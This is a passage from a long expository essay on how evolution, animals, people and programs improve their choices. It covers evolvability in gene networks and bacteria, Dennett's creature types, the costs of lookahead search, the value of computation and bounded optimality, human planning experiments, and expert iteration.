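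Their best-developed case concerns the connections through which genes turn one another up or down. In a neural network, training strengthens the connections that lead to better results. In a gene network, mutations change the connections at random, and selection keeps the changes that produce fitter organisms. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016), a plain account of this research, gives the example of limb length. If each leg's length varies independently, a taller animal needs several mutations, and an animal with only some of them may limp. If the genes are connected so that all the legs grow together, a single mutation can produce a taller animal that walks properly.

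Suppose selection has repeatedly switched between favouring taller and shorter animals. Connections that keep the legs equal in length will have been useful each time, and they should also help if the environment later favours a height the species has never had. But they would make adaptation harder if it favoured longer front legs alone.

*Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) uses learning theory to explain how past selection could help organisms adapt to new environments. A system trained on past cases can do well on new ones if they share some underlying structure. Engineers call this generalisation, and it requires no advance knowledge of the future. The paper is replying to the objection that natural selection can't adapt organisms to an environment they haven't met, and that producing only arrangements that suited past environments looks like ordinary evolution.

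Learning systems can also over-fit, meaning they fit past examples too closely and do badly on new ones. *How evolution learns to generalise* found the same problem in models of gene regulation. Noisy environments and a penalty for each connection between genes reduced it, much as noise and penalties for complexity do in machine learning. Barnett's bacteria may be an example of close fitting, since they became very good at switching between two particular forms.

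Very large neural networks often generalise better than smaller ones, even though older statistical theory predicted that they would merely memorise their training data. In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, Frank (2026) argues that the same should be true of gene networks, so yeast should generalise better than bacteria, and animals and plants better than yeast. He offers no new data, and it is unclear how much of the theory applies to gene networks, because training a neural network usually involves calculating which small changes would reduce its errors, while natural selection depends on mutations that arise by chance.

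Even a close match between the equations wouldn't show that evolution plans, only that it resembles the way people acquire good habits through long practice, without thinking about what to do next.

### Did one improvement speed up the next?

Yudkowsky's claim that evolution's meta level has been almost entirely protected now looks too strong. Watson and colleagues point out that variation, selection and inheritance all change over evolutionary time. For instance, single cells that once reproduced independently became parts of bodies that reproduce as wholes. Yudkowsky already listed sex among his few exceptions, but Barnett's bacteria changed the mutation rate of one important gene within three years. Ordinary selection seems able to produce smaller changes like this, at least under favourable conditions.

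Such changes built on one another in one fairly clear case in Barnett's experiment, where the gene's higher activity made slips more frequent and so made the first duplication more likely. The duplications could in principle have kept accelerating, because each extra copy makes further copies easier to gain. But in the main experiment, every lineage that built up copies later went back to one, apparently because the vials held so many cells for so many days that a faster rate brought little extra benefit.

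The researchers then made the task harder. They started 32 lineages with one extra copy, cut the population size by a factor of 30 and allowed only 24 hours per switch. Most lineages managed the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of those failed the next one. Lineages that had gained copies survived, and after ten switches the remaining lineages averaged eight extra copies, with a maximum of 16. The improvement therefore resumed when faster switching gave a larger advantage.

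Quick switching also left more time for other useful mutations to spread. When cells lost the mat form through a change in the repeats, 21 per cent of the switches came with an additional mutation, compared with 6 per cent of other switches. In one lineage, two of these mutations together made mat-builders about 40 per cent fitter. This sped up ordinary adaptation, but there is no sign that it further improved the way the bacteria varied.

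Sex can make a higher mutation rate more valuable. In MacKay's model, a sexual population can tolerate a mutation rate roughly √*G* times as high as an asexual one, because recombination and selection remove harmful mutations more efficiently. This fits the strong performance of Peabody and colleagues' bacteria with both sex and a raised mutation rate. But the researchers supplied both changes, so the experiment can't show that either would have helped the other to evolve.

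A swap test would be more direct, and someone could run one between an early and a late strain of Barnett's bacteria, because the researchers froze a sample of every colony they selected. To pass, the late strain would have to evolve its next increase in evolvability sooner than the early strain, or evolve a larger one, because switching faster would not be enough.

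## Choosing by simulating outcomes

Each bacterial variant has to live or die before selection can act on it, no matter how good the lineage becomes at producing useful variants. An animal that can predict an action's outcome can reject the action without performing it. This saves time and sometimes the animal's life, but the computation needed rises steeply with the number of steps predicted.

### Four kinds of creature

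In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), the philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted creatures by how they arrive at good behaviour. Suppose one of each kind comes to a frozen pond.

A Darwinian creature crosses the ice or turns back according to the tendencies it was born with, so only natural selection can improve what its descendants do. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries things and repeats whatever brings a reward. If it survives stepping on thin ice, it may learn to avoid it. A Popperian creature imagines the ice breaking and stays on the bank. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this ability "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". A Gregorian creature reads the warning sign. Dennett named it after the psychologist Richard Gregory, who thought that well-designed tools make their users more intelligent and that words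 are among the most important tools.

Dennett pointed out that a Popperian creature must already have a great deal of information about the world, because otherwise its imagined trials would be no better than guesses. The information doesn't have to be a miniature copy of the world that reproduces physical properties such as the heat of a stove.

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, argues that Dennett sometimes makes it too easy to count as Popperian. Dennett included any animal that uses information about its surroundings to narrow down what it tries, so fish count. Godfrey-Smith objects that even simple association would qualify by that standard, as when Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell came before food. He reserves the name for animals that can work out what would happen if they did something, and thinks people may be the only clear case. He also doubts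 that the four kinds form a ladder, since learning from others is more widespread among animals than planning.

One of his examples is an animal that sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. It can easily learn to look for fruit on windy days, but realising that it could shake the branch itself requires some grasp of cause and effect. In 2014 the psychologist Alex Taylor and his colleagues gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a puzzle box that posed a similar problem. The children solved it, but the crows only repeated actions that had already earned them food. A single experiment can't show that crows never reason about causes, but this one does separate repeating a rewarded action from working out a new one, which can look the same to an observer.

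Impressive results are not good evidence of planning either. Beavers build dams that take months to finish, yet when a researcher played recordings of running water through loudspeakers, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Dennett uses this case to show that natural selection can give an animal an elaborate policy even when the animal has little idea what the policy is for.

### How planning works and what it costs

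A simple planner goes through these steps:

1. List the actions available now.
2. Use a model to predict the situation each action would lead to.
3. Do the same from each predicted situation, until the planner has looked a chosen number of steps ahead.
4. Score the situations at the end.
5. Carry the scores back to the present. Where the planner will choose, it takes the best score, and where an opponent will choose, it takes the worst.
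6. Take the first action of the best plan, see what really happens, and start again.

Suppose Black has two possible moves in a board game, and they score 2.3 and 1.8 at first glance. Black looks further into the first and finds that White has three replies, leading to scores of 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White will choose the reply that leaves Black with 0.3, so the first move is worth only 0.3, and the second, at 1.8, now looks better.

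The trouble is the number of sequences. With *b* options at each step and *d* steps, there are *b*ᵈ of them. If a planner has 30 options at each step and looks four steps ahead, that makes 810,000. With enough computation to examine *N* sequences, it can look

*d* = ln *N* / ln *b*

steps ahead. Ten times as much computation therefore adds ln 10 / ln 30, or about 0.7 of a step. Looking eight steps ahead instead of four would take 810,000 times as much.

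Pruning, which means dropping some branches without exploring them, helps far more. If the planner can cut 30 options to the most promising five at each step, four steps require only 625 sequences, and the original 810,000 are enough for eight steps. The risk is that the right option was among the 25 discarded. Some pruning in two-player games avoids this risk. Suppose Black has already found a move that guarantees a score of 2. If White has a reply to a second move that holds Black to 1, Black can reject the second move without checking White's other 29 replies. A planner that always happens to examine the strongest moves first can reach the same decision as a full search by scoring just 1,799 of the 810,000 final positions.

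Both kinds of pruning work best when the planner can estimate how good a situation is before exploring it. Better estimates also reduce how far ahead it needs to look. With perfect estimates, it could look one step ahead, compare 30 results and choose the best. Programs can improve their estimates by training on the results of their own searches, so a system's current planning can reduce the amount of computation its later planning needs.

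Errors in the model also limit how far ahead it is worth looking. If each predicted step has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, a four-step prediction is entirely right about 81 per cent of the time and a ten-step prediction about 60 per cent. If the errors are small and random and add up, their typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is twice as large after four steps as after one. A consistent error can grow faster, because each prediction starts from the mistakes in the previous one.

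A planner that compares more options has more chances to find one that its model overrates. If 30 options are equally good and their scores have random errors that follow a bell curve, the option with the highest score will on average look better than it is by about two standard deviations of the error. Planning again after every real step helps, because the planner can replace a wrong prediction with what actually happened, but it can't undo a disastrous first step.

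### Getting past a bad first step

Sometimes the movers from the first section can get the sofa inside only by taking the door off its hinges. This takes ten minutes and doesn't move the sofa, so they will never do it if they judge each action by how much closer it brings the sofa to the living room. They will remove the door if they look two steps ahead and compare where each plan leaves the sofa.

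*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes a phone game in which players collect gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solves some puzzles, but in others it leads to a dead end, and the player has to plan up to eight gems ahead.

Foresight would also help with the two mutations that took natural selection an average of 500,000 generations in the earlier example. To choose the first mutation, A, which is harmful alone, a planner must know that the second, B, is possible, that the two will be useful together, and that the population can withstand the harm until B is added. The planner couldn't learn how A and B work together by measuring each one separately.

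The planner also has to find the right pair of changes. The genome of *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters, and each can change into three others, which gives nearly 14 million single changes and almost 100 trillion pairs. Foresight is of little use unless the planner's model lets it rule out nearly all of them. Biologists later put the DNA arrangement for eating citrate into prepared bacteria on purpose, but they knew which change to make only because they had sequenced bacteria that had evolved it by natural selection.

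### Evidence that people look ahead

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues found in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023) that people seem to look further ahead as they get better at a game. They used a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a four-by-nine board. The game is easy to learn but has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions, too many for anyone to memorise.

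The researchers wrote a program that plays somewhat like a person. It scores positions by counting patterns of pieces, sometimes overlooks a pattern, drops moves that look weak and searches further along the ones that look strong. They adjusted it to fit each player's moves and then measured how deeply it searched. It correctly predicted about 41 per cent of the moves that they had not used for fitting.

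A program could match people's moves without working the way they do, so the researchers also compared it with other behaviour. Players tended to take longer over positions where the program searched longer (a correlation of 0.35). In a smaller experiment with ten people, players tended to look at the squares the program considered (a correlation of 0.54). This is decent evidence that people explore sequences of moves, though how they do it could still differ considerably from the program's method.

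Thirty people then played over five sessions, and their ratings rose by about 90 Elo points. A player rated 90 points above an opponent can expect to score about 63 per cent against them. The researchers attributed 36 of the points gained to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The players also became slightly less accurate at judging how much each pattern was worth, which lowered their ratings by about 7 points. Among 1,000 users of a phone version, planning depth also rose with practice. These users were worse at judging the worth of patterns to begin with, and they improved.

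Thinking for longer was less useful than practice. People given 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move planned more deeply when they had more time, but played no better. Based on the fitted program, this may have been because they overlooked more patterns at the 20-second limit.

The exact search depths are uncertain. The program fitted people best when it searched four to six moves ahead. A version that stopped searching once its decision was unlikely to change gave lower depths, though depth still rose with expertise. Even in the main version, random error accumulates along each line, so only the first few moves form a definite plan. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* suggests that people facing an unfamiliar game simulate it quickly and not very deeply.

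In *Searching for answers*, a comment on the experiment, Gobet and Waters (2023) explain that psychologists have long argued over whether experts mostly recognise patterns or mostly search ahead. Van Opheusden's team found that stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that matter in the game. They suggest that this lets a player evaluate more positions in the same time and so look further ahead. If so, practice improves planning partly by making each step faster. The players became better at choosing moves, but the experiment didn't test whether they would also learn their next game faster.

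### When planning is worth it for an animal

Planning takes time, and a well-practised habit may do just as well. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) compared planning with habit in simulations of an animal trying to reach safety while a predator hunted it. The planning animal could simulate up to 5,000 situations before each move. With four directions to choose from, this let it look only about six moves ahead, although safety was at least 14 moves away. Looking 14 moves ahead would have meant considering about 268 million sequences. The habit-driven animal picked a route that had worked before and followed it to the end, whatever the predator did.

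Habit did as well as planning in open surroundings, because the best move was nearly always to keep to the edges. It also did as well among dense obstacles, where there were few good routes. Planning had a clear advantage where patches of cover alternated with open ground, roughly as in a savanna. There the planning animals hid behind obstacles and changed course as the predator moved. They lost much of this advantage when they couldn't see far, because they often didn't know where the predator was.

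Animals can see about 100 times further in air than in water, so Mugan and MacIver suggest that moving onto land helped planning to evolve in vertebrates. The idea is plausible, but their simulation favored planning. The planning animal had a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator behaved, which no real animal has. The animal it was compared with couldn't swerve when the predator came into view, although real animals acting on habit often can.

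Still, a mixed version survived about as often as the version that planned all the time. It used habit in poorly connected places and planned only when entering or crossing places with many open routes. Rats in mazes show a similar pattern. They pause at forks, and brain cells that normally represent the rat's location become active in sequences that run ahead of it along the possible paths. This looks very much like trying out routes mentally, though the activity alone doesn't prove that the rat uses it to choose.

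### Is thought blind too?

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention. A mind produces ideas without knowing which will work and keeps the ones that do, which makes thinking much more like natural selection than it feels. An obvious objection is that people rarely propose things at random. When a sofa is stuck in a doorway, for example, the movers consider only actions that might free it. *The Principle of Blind Variation* answers that the movers' expectations came from earlier trial and error. Foresight would then consist of remembered results, which guide later attempts.

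In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, Dennett (1975) gave a good reason to want an account like this. He argued that psychology must not explain intelligence by assuming more intelligence. If people have good ideas because something clever in the brain selects which ideas to propose, we still have to explain the clever thing. Natural selection explains good design without a designer, and Dennett thought psychology needed the same sort of explanation. However, this only requires that the ability to make good guesses has an unintelligent origin, so the guesses people make today need not be blind.

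Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, defended Campbell's theory by making it more precise. He thought the argument had lasted half a century because neither side had defined creativity or blindness. He described each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1: the probability *p* that the person comes up with it at the start, its actual usefulness *u*, and how far the person knows its usefulness in advance, *v*. His measures are

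sightedness = *puv*

creativity = (1 − *p*)*u*(1 − *v*)

Suppose a plumber reaches for the usual wrench, knowing that it will work. With *p* and *v* at 0.9 and *u* at 1, the idea has a sightedness of 0.81 and a creativity of 0.01. If she instead tries an unlikely trick and is surprised that it works, with *p* and *v* both at 0.1, its sightedness is 0.01 and its creativity is 0.81. If the trick fails, *u* is zero and so are both scores. *Creativity and Sightedness* (2015) concludes that blind ideas must vary the most in how creative they are.

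These definitions allow for degrees, which is an improvement on calling all thought blind. But they count an idea as creative only to the extent that it was improbable and its value unknown, so creative ideas score low on sightedness largely by definition. To find out whether people's best ideas really have a low *p* and a low *v*, researchers would have to measure both before the person knows how the idea turned out.

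Critics of the theory say that people's proposals respond to one another. Gabora (2013) discusses the sketches Picasso made for his painting *Guernica*. Each sketch affected the criteria by which he judged the next, so in her view he was not selecting from a generation of rivals. This seems to describe some creative work correctly, but selection can still occur when the criteria change. Natural selection also favours different traits as conditions change, and earlier variants can help change those conditions. Her point is a stronger objection to the word "blind", because an artist who corrects the faults of one sketch in the next is using what he learned from the first before anyone tests the second.

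An experiment could distinguish between some of these views, much as Luria and Delbrück's did for bacteria. Researchers could ask one group of people for ideas about a problem and another group for ideas about a related problem. Judges who don't know which group an idea came from would then rate all the ideas as solutions to the first problem. If variation were strictly blind to the task, the first group's ideas would be rated no higher. For everyday problems they surely would be rated higher, and a four-in-a-row player who considers only a handful of promising squares is not proposing moves blindly either. The result is less obvious for rare creative leaps. A further experiment could test whether a person's later ideas are better than the earlier ones because of what the earlier ones revealed.

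None of this would refute Campbell's broader claim, since the advantage could still come from trials made long ago. Guidance that never came from a trial is a better challenge. Pavlov's dogs learned to expect food after a bell by hearing it before food arrived, without trying out any action, and Godfrey-Smith stresses that this kind of learning differs from trial and error. A defender could correctly reply that natural selection produced the dogs' ability to learn associations. But then Campbell's claim is about where brains came from, which few of his critics would deny, and we would learn much less from it about how a brain works once it exists or how many new trials it can avoid.

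### Can a determined mind choose?

Another doubt is whether the movers selected anything, however well their foresight worked. If the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, they were always going to turn the sofa the way they did, and the alternatives they considered were never going to happen.

Gary Drescher's talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) describes a simulated world in which a program determines every event. A creature in that world can go right, where there is fruit, or left, where there is a cliff. It works out what would happen in each case and goes right. It never goes left because it considered going left and saw the cliff. Drescher compares choosing to adding up a list of numbers, which a calculator really does even though its answer is determined in advance.

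On this account, options are alternatives that the chooser represents, and a selection process can compare them even if only one will occur. A creature that refused to consider them because the future was fixed would do worse than one that chose. Drescher admits that he has no formal theory of what "would happen if" means when the action can't happen. He also uses the idea to argue that people can sensibly act for the sake of things their actions don't cause, but his description of choosing doesn't depend on that more controversial argument.

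Incompatibilists, who think determinism rules out free will, can accept Drescher's account of what happens inside the program and still deny that it amounts to choosing. If the distant past and the laws of nature together imply that the creature goes right, and the creature controls neither, it's hard to see how going left was ever up to it. Keil, in *Welche Fähigkeiten gäbe es in einer deterministischen Welt?*, defends an especially strong version of this view, that a deterministic world would contain no actions or powers to act. His opponents say that determinism rules out only a very specific kind of ability, which free will doesn't need. Keil replies that this confuses having an ability with having the opportunity to use it, and leaves out the power to choose between alternatives.

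Philosophers also disagree about what a person must believe while deliberating. *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* describes the two main positions. Some philosophers hold that deliberating commits us to believing in a freedom that determinism would rule out. Others, including Dennett, think it requires only that we don't yet know what we will do. The second view fits planning better, because a planner usually has to run the search to find out which action it will take, even if the result was already determined.

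Keil's objection matters a great deal for whether anyone deserves credit or blame for a choice, but less for whether foresight can improve choices. If someone reminds the movers about the radiator behind the door, they will turn the sofa a different way and are more likely to get it inside, whether or not the reminder was determined.

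## Deciding how long and by what method to deliberate

Planning takes time and effort that could go to something else, so a planner has to choose how much to plan and what to think about. More thinking isn't always better. For example, extra time per move didn't help the four-in-a-row players.

### What a thought is worth

Suppose the movers can bring the sofa in through the front door (option A), which they know will work, or over the back balcony (option B), which would save a lot of carrying if the sofa fits. A is worth 5 to them. B is worth 10 if the sofa fits and −2 if it jams, and the two outcomes look equally likely. B is worth 4 on average, so without further thought they should take A and get 5.

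They have all the measurements but haven't done the geometry. If they do it, half the time they will find that the balcony works and get 10, and half the time they will go back to the front door and get 5, for an average of 7.5. The geometry is therefore worth up to 2.5. If the effort subtracts 1, they still gain 1.5, but if it subtracts 3, they should start carrying without doing the geometry.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a theory on this comparison around 1990. In the version that *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives, the value of a computation *c* to someone with beliefs *b* is

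VOC(*c*, *b*) = expected improvement in the decision − cost of computing

where the person does *c* and then goes on thinking, or stops, in the best possible way. When no computation has a positive value, it is time to act. The idea is older than the theory. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace it to 1968, when I. J. Good, of the intelligence explosion hypothesis, was one of two people who proposed it independently. Good wanted to use it to control search in chess.

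A thought has value only if it might change the choice. If the front door were worth 9, the movers' geometry would be worth only half a point, and if the door were worth 10, the geometry would be worth nothing. The geometry is worth most, 3 points, when the door is worth 4 and the two options look equally good. If the geometry is right only 80 per cent of the time, its value falls from 2.5 points to 1.3. Below about 58 per cent accuracy it is worthless, because even a favourable answer would leave the balcony looking worse than the door.

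Which option is most worth investigating can depend on the value of another option that is already known. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, another is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and a third has a known value. Finding out the true value of either uncertain option reduces the payoff by 0.2. If the known option is very poor, the first option is the one to investigate, because the second already looks best and would still look best even at its lower value. If the known option is worth 1, the second is the one to investigate. A planner therefore can't rank its possible thoughts once and work down the list.

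### Knowing when to stop

Calculating the exact value of a computation means considering everything the planner might think afterwards, which is usually impossible. Russell and Wefald simplified this by estimating how much one more computation would help if the planner had to act immediately after it. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) lists this among several approximations, along with splitting the problem into smaller ones that each compare one action with its best alternative. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that some reasoning about what to compute can work better than either no such reasoning or the full calculation.

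A planner that uses the one-step estimate tends to stop too early. Suppose A is worth 11, while B is worth 20 if two independent conditions both hold and nothing otherwise, and each condition has a probability of one half. Checking one condition can't change the decision, because even after good news B is worth only 10 on average, so the planner never makes the first check. Yet checking both gives a one-in-four chance to gain 9, which is worth 2.25 on average. Natural selection has much the same difficulty with a pair of mutations when the first is useless alone. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step estimate favours more thinking, so does the exact calculation, which means the planner never deliberates for too long.

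The paper also proves that an ideal planner's average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. If perfect information is worth 2.5 to the movers and each step of geometry costs 0.1, they should take no more than 25 steps on average.

A single deliberation can still run longer than the decision seems to justify. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time, and the two rates are equally likely. The planner can simulate the second option with little computation. If a pair of simulations produces one success and one failure, which happens about 44 per cent of the time, the planner is exactly as uncertain as before. If the first pair was worth running, so is the next, since stopping wouldn't recover the computation already used.

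Imagined trials also need different rules from real ones. Successful Go programs chose which moves to simulate using a method from the mathematics of slot machines, where every pull of a bad machine loses money. But simulating a bad move usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues argue that the slot-machine method therefore simulates poor-looking moves too rarely, and that it also provides no way to decide when to stop. Their own method, which estimates the value of each simulation, did better in Go.

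### Deciding whether to decide

The movers still have to judge whether the geometry is worth doing, which also takes thought. Suppose it would take either 1 or 4 units of effort, with equal chances. The average is 2.5, exactly what the geometry is worth, so on average they gain nothing by doing it. If they could first find out how hard it was, they would do the easy version and skip the hard one, for an average gain of 0.75. Finding out is therefore worth up to 0.75 units of effort, but they would also have to decide whether to find out.

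The stakes have shrunk from 2.5 to 0.75, and soon another round of such questions won't be worth the effort. The regress therefore often takes little effort, but it doesn't go away, because the movers still need some way to notice that they have gone far enough.

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, used the regress to attack a general view of intelligence, that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers the right rules for it. People can consider rules well or badly, so on this view they would first have to consider rules for doing that, and no intelligent act could begin. Ryle compared this to a world where people can get money only by borrowing and nobody has any to lend. He also gave the example of a poor chess player who memorises every maxim a strong player can offer. The player may still not see which maxim fits the position, and a maxim about choosing maxims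 would leave him with the same problem.

Ryle concluded that people must know how to do things before they can know rules for doing them. Some philosophers reply that knowledge of facts can guide an action automatically, without the person considering it further. Julia Tanney objects, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, that this doesn't explain why the automatic process gets things right. Natural selection or training could explain it, but then both sides would agree that deliberation starts from abilities the person did not choose by deliberating.

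### What Lipman proved

Economists often explain poor choices by saying that finding the best action takes too much work. They then assume that people choose the best procedure for deciding, given how much work deciding takes. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks whether this is consistent, since people who can't find the best action may be no more able to find the best procedure.

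He imagines someone choosing between $100 and a payment set by a complicated formula, such as nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person can read the formula without knowing what it pays. They can choose either payment or try to work out what the formula pays first. If they don't know how hard that is, they have further options, such as buying a book of algorithms, and they may be unsure about the book too.

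Start with a set of options *O*, and let *F*(*O*) be the set that also contains every available way of resolving the person's uncertainty about *O*. The regress consists of applying *F* again and again. Lipman asks whether it ever reaches a fixed point, a set for which

*O* = *F*(*O*)

At that point, the model would already cover every way the person could think about the options, including ways of thinking about how to think.

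Lipman proves that such a set exists. Going through all the finite levels usually isn't enough, because a procedure could use one computation from each level and so belong to none of them. He therefore continues the construction with the transfinite numbers of set theory, which continue past all the ordinary counting numbers, and shows that it eventually stops growing. Only the economist building the model goes through this sequence, while the person being modeled picks whichever option in the final set looks best.

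The proof needs a cap on how many separate aspects of the uncertainty one computation can draw on, though the cap can be infinite. Lipman also assumes that adding options doesn't change how the person sees the old ones. Most importantly, he takes people's initial impressions as given, however mistaken they are, so a mover convinced that geometry never helps will choose "optimally" in this sense by never doing any. The proof also doesn't show how to construct the fixed point, and no procedure in it can resolve the uncertainty about itself. Lipman therefore makes a respectable case that economists can assume optimal procedures without contradicting themselves, but his result is little help to someone who wants better procedures.

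### Where the regress can end

A fixed rule set by evolution or a designer can end the regress. The economist Herbert Simon studied "satisficing", or searching until some option reaches a preset standard. Many chess programs look a set number of moves ahead. Such rules take almost no effort to apply, but following one doesn't reveal whether the preset number is any good. If the movers accept anything worth at least 5, they will take the front door every time, even when they could see at a glance that the sofa fits over the balcony. The rule stays the same until evolution or the designer changes it.

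Learned estimates of when deliberation helps can change with experience. An experienced mover may know, without calculating, that working out the geometry helps in narrow stairwells and wastes time at wide doors. Practice improves her estimates but may not improve how she learns them. Her estimates are also least reliable in unfamiliar buildings, where deciding well whether to deliberate could matter most.

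Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, approach the problem from outside the mind that is deciding. They dismiss the ideal of a program that eventually finds the right answer, since a chess program could meet it by finding the right move 10⁵⁰ times too late. Choosing the best deliberation for each separate decision is no better, because that choice is often harder than the original one. They propose looking for the best program that a given machine can run:

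*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), over all programs *l* that run on *M*

Here *M* is the machine, *E* is the environment and *V* measures how well the program does there. Russell and Subramanian call a program bounded-optimal if it has the highest *V* of any program that *M* can run. *V* already accounts for the time spent thinking, because a program that thinks for too long acts too late. The best program may never reason about its own reasoning. They show how to construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, and use an automated mail sorter as their example.

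However, a designer has to find the program. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible programs of 1,000 bits, too many to try them all, so the designer has to decide how long to keep looking. One search can serve many decisions, though. If the search uses 1,000 units and finds a program that gains an extra 0.5 units per decision, the gains make up for the search after 2,000 decisions. But the machine itself stays the same, and a change in the environment can make the program a poor choice.

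Even the best program will sometimes act badly, because avoiding every mistake would take too long. The philosopher David Thorstad discusses this puzzle alongside the regress in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*. The paper describes one strategy that relaxes the standards for a rational action, and another that judges the action by the deliberation behind it. Bounded optimality is closer to the second, since it accepts a bad move if no better program could run on the same machine.

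### How well people choose what to think about

Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, tested how people use limited thinking by making it visible. Participants moved a cartoon spider three steps across a web, gaining or losing 5 or 10 points at each stop. The points were hidden, but participants could click a stop to reveal its value before they moved. Each click made them wait three seconds. At first they could click only stops next to the start or to one they had already revealed, much as a planner looks ahead one step at a time.

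Deciding how to plan was much more complicated than moving the spider, because the spider could be in only 17 places, while the problem of choosing what to reveal had more than four billion possible states. The researchers used a computer to calculate the best strategy and compared it with what people did.

In the first experiment, 95 people played 25 rounds each. On average, they earned 0.92 points less per round than the best strategy could have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking, which puts them about five-sixths of the way from random to optimal. The optimal model best predicted the behavior of 45 people. A simpler rule, to keep exploring whichever path currently looked most promising, was a better fit for another 41, but that rule was also nearly optimal in this task.

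People also changed their strategy to suit the problem. In a second experiment, with 298 participants, people tended to compare the first stops when a web had its largest gains and losses at the start of each path, and to follow a path to its end when the largest values were there. In a third experiment, 291 people could click anywhere, and those whose webs had the largest values at the end often began there and worked backwards.

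People departed from the optimal model in consistent ways. In the third experiment, where the size of the values didn't depend on position, they explored forwards from an already revealed stop 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for the model. This habit hurt their results only slightly. When deciding to stop, they were also less sensitive than the model to the gap between the best path and the next best. Once adjusted for the forward habit, the optimal model predicted behaviour better than combinations of simpler rules in seven of the eight environments across four experiments.

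This is good evidence that people can direct their thinking well, but weaker evidence that they do the right amount of it. The researchers inferred the penalty for a click from each person's behaviour, so someone who hardly planned could still count as optimal if their inferred penalty was high enough. The task also made planning unusually easy. Unlike in career planning, every result stayed on screen, moves always had the expected effect, and participants practised with immediate feedback.

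### Learning when to think

It is unclear how people came so close to a strategy so hard to compute. The one-step estimate predicted their clicks poorly. Callaway and colleagues suggest that people may learn good planning strategies from experience, but can't explain how people would learn them so quickly.

Language models raise a similar problem, because they can write out their reasoning before answering and every extra word uses computation. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies Russell and Wefald's value of computation to them. Suppose long reasoning raises a model's chance of a correct answer from 60 to 90 per cent on a hard problem, and from 98 to 99 per cent on an easy one. If the extra computation is worthwhile only for a gain of more than 5 percentage points, the model should reason at length only about the hard problem. A developer can encourage this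 during training by rewarding correct answers and subtracting a penalty for length. The model can then learn how long to reason without having to calculate the value of each thought as it goes.

The developer still has to set the penalty for long reasoning. Long reasoning would be worthwhile on both problems if the penalty were half a percentage point, and on neither if it were 40 points. If the penalty is wrong, further training will only make the model more reliably reason for too long or too briefly.

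## Training the chooser on the results of its own search

A mover who has worked out how to get a deep sofa through a narrow door can skip the geometry next time and think about something harder, like the corner behind the door. Programs can learn in much the same way by repeating three steps:

1. Search ahead, starting from the current policy's suggestions, to find better choices than the policy would make unaided.
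2. Train the policy to make those choices at once, without the search.
3. Search again, starting from the better policy.

### When a round can't make things worse

Let *v*_π(*s*) be the total reward a chooser can expect if it starts in situation *s* and follows policy π from then on. Let *q*_π(*s*, *a*) be the total it can expect if it takes action *a* once and then goes back to π. The policy improvement theorem says that if a new policy π′ satisfies

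*q*_π(*s*, π′(*s*)) ≥ *v*_π(*s*) in every situation *s*

then

*v*_π′(*s*) ≥ *v*_π(*s*) in every situation *s*.

Suppose the sofa has to pass two doors. The movers usually push it through upright, which takes 10 minutes at each door, but tilting it takes only 4. Tilting at the first door and then going back to the habit takes 14 minutes instead of 20, and tilting at the second takes 4 instead of 10. Each change helps on its own, so the theorem guarantees that making both is no worse than the old habit, and here it cuts the total to 8 minutes. If tilting at the first door left the sofa badly placed for the second, *q* would already include the delay.

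The proof replaces the old policy with the new one, one step at a time. By assumption, using the new policy for only the first step is at least as good as never using it. For the same reason, using it for the second step too is no worse, wherever the first step led, and continuing like this replaces every step. If no single change helps in any situation, the policy is already the best possible. With a finite number of situations and actions, there are only finitely many fixed policies, so the improvements must eventually end.

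Learned approximations break several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes exact values, but a program usually has only estimates. If each estimate can be off by 0.1, a change that looks harmless can lose 0.2 at each step, and over 100 steps the new policy could end up 20 worse. The theorem also assumes that the program can change its choice in one situation without affecting the others, but training a neural network on one position alters its choices elsewhere. Finally, the program trains only on situations it has met, and its new policy may lead it into different ones.

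Playing against a copy of oneself adds another problem, because the opponent changes too. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to constant rock is paper, the best reply to constant paper is scissors, and the best reply to constant scissors is rock again.

### Expert iteration in Hex

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls its version of the loop "expert iteration". The search is the expert, and a neural network is the apprentice that learns to imitate it. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes this as approximate policy iteration that looks several steps ahead in each round, whereas the simplest version looks only one step ahead.

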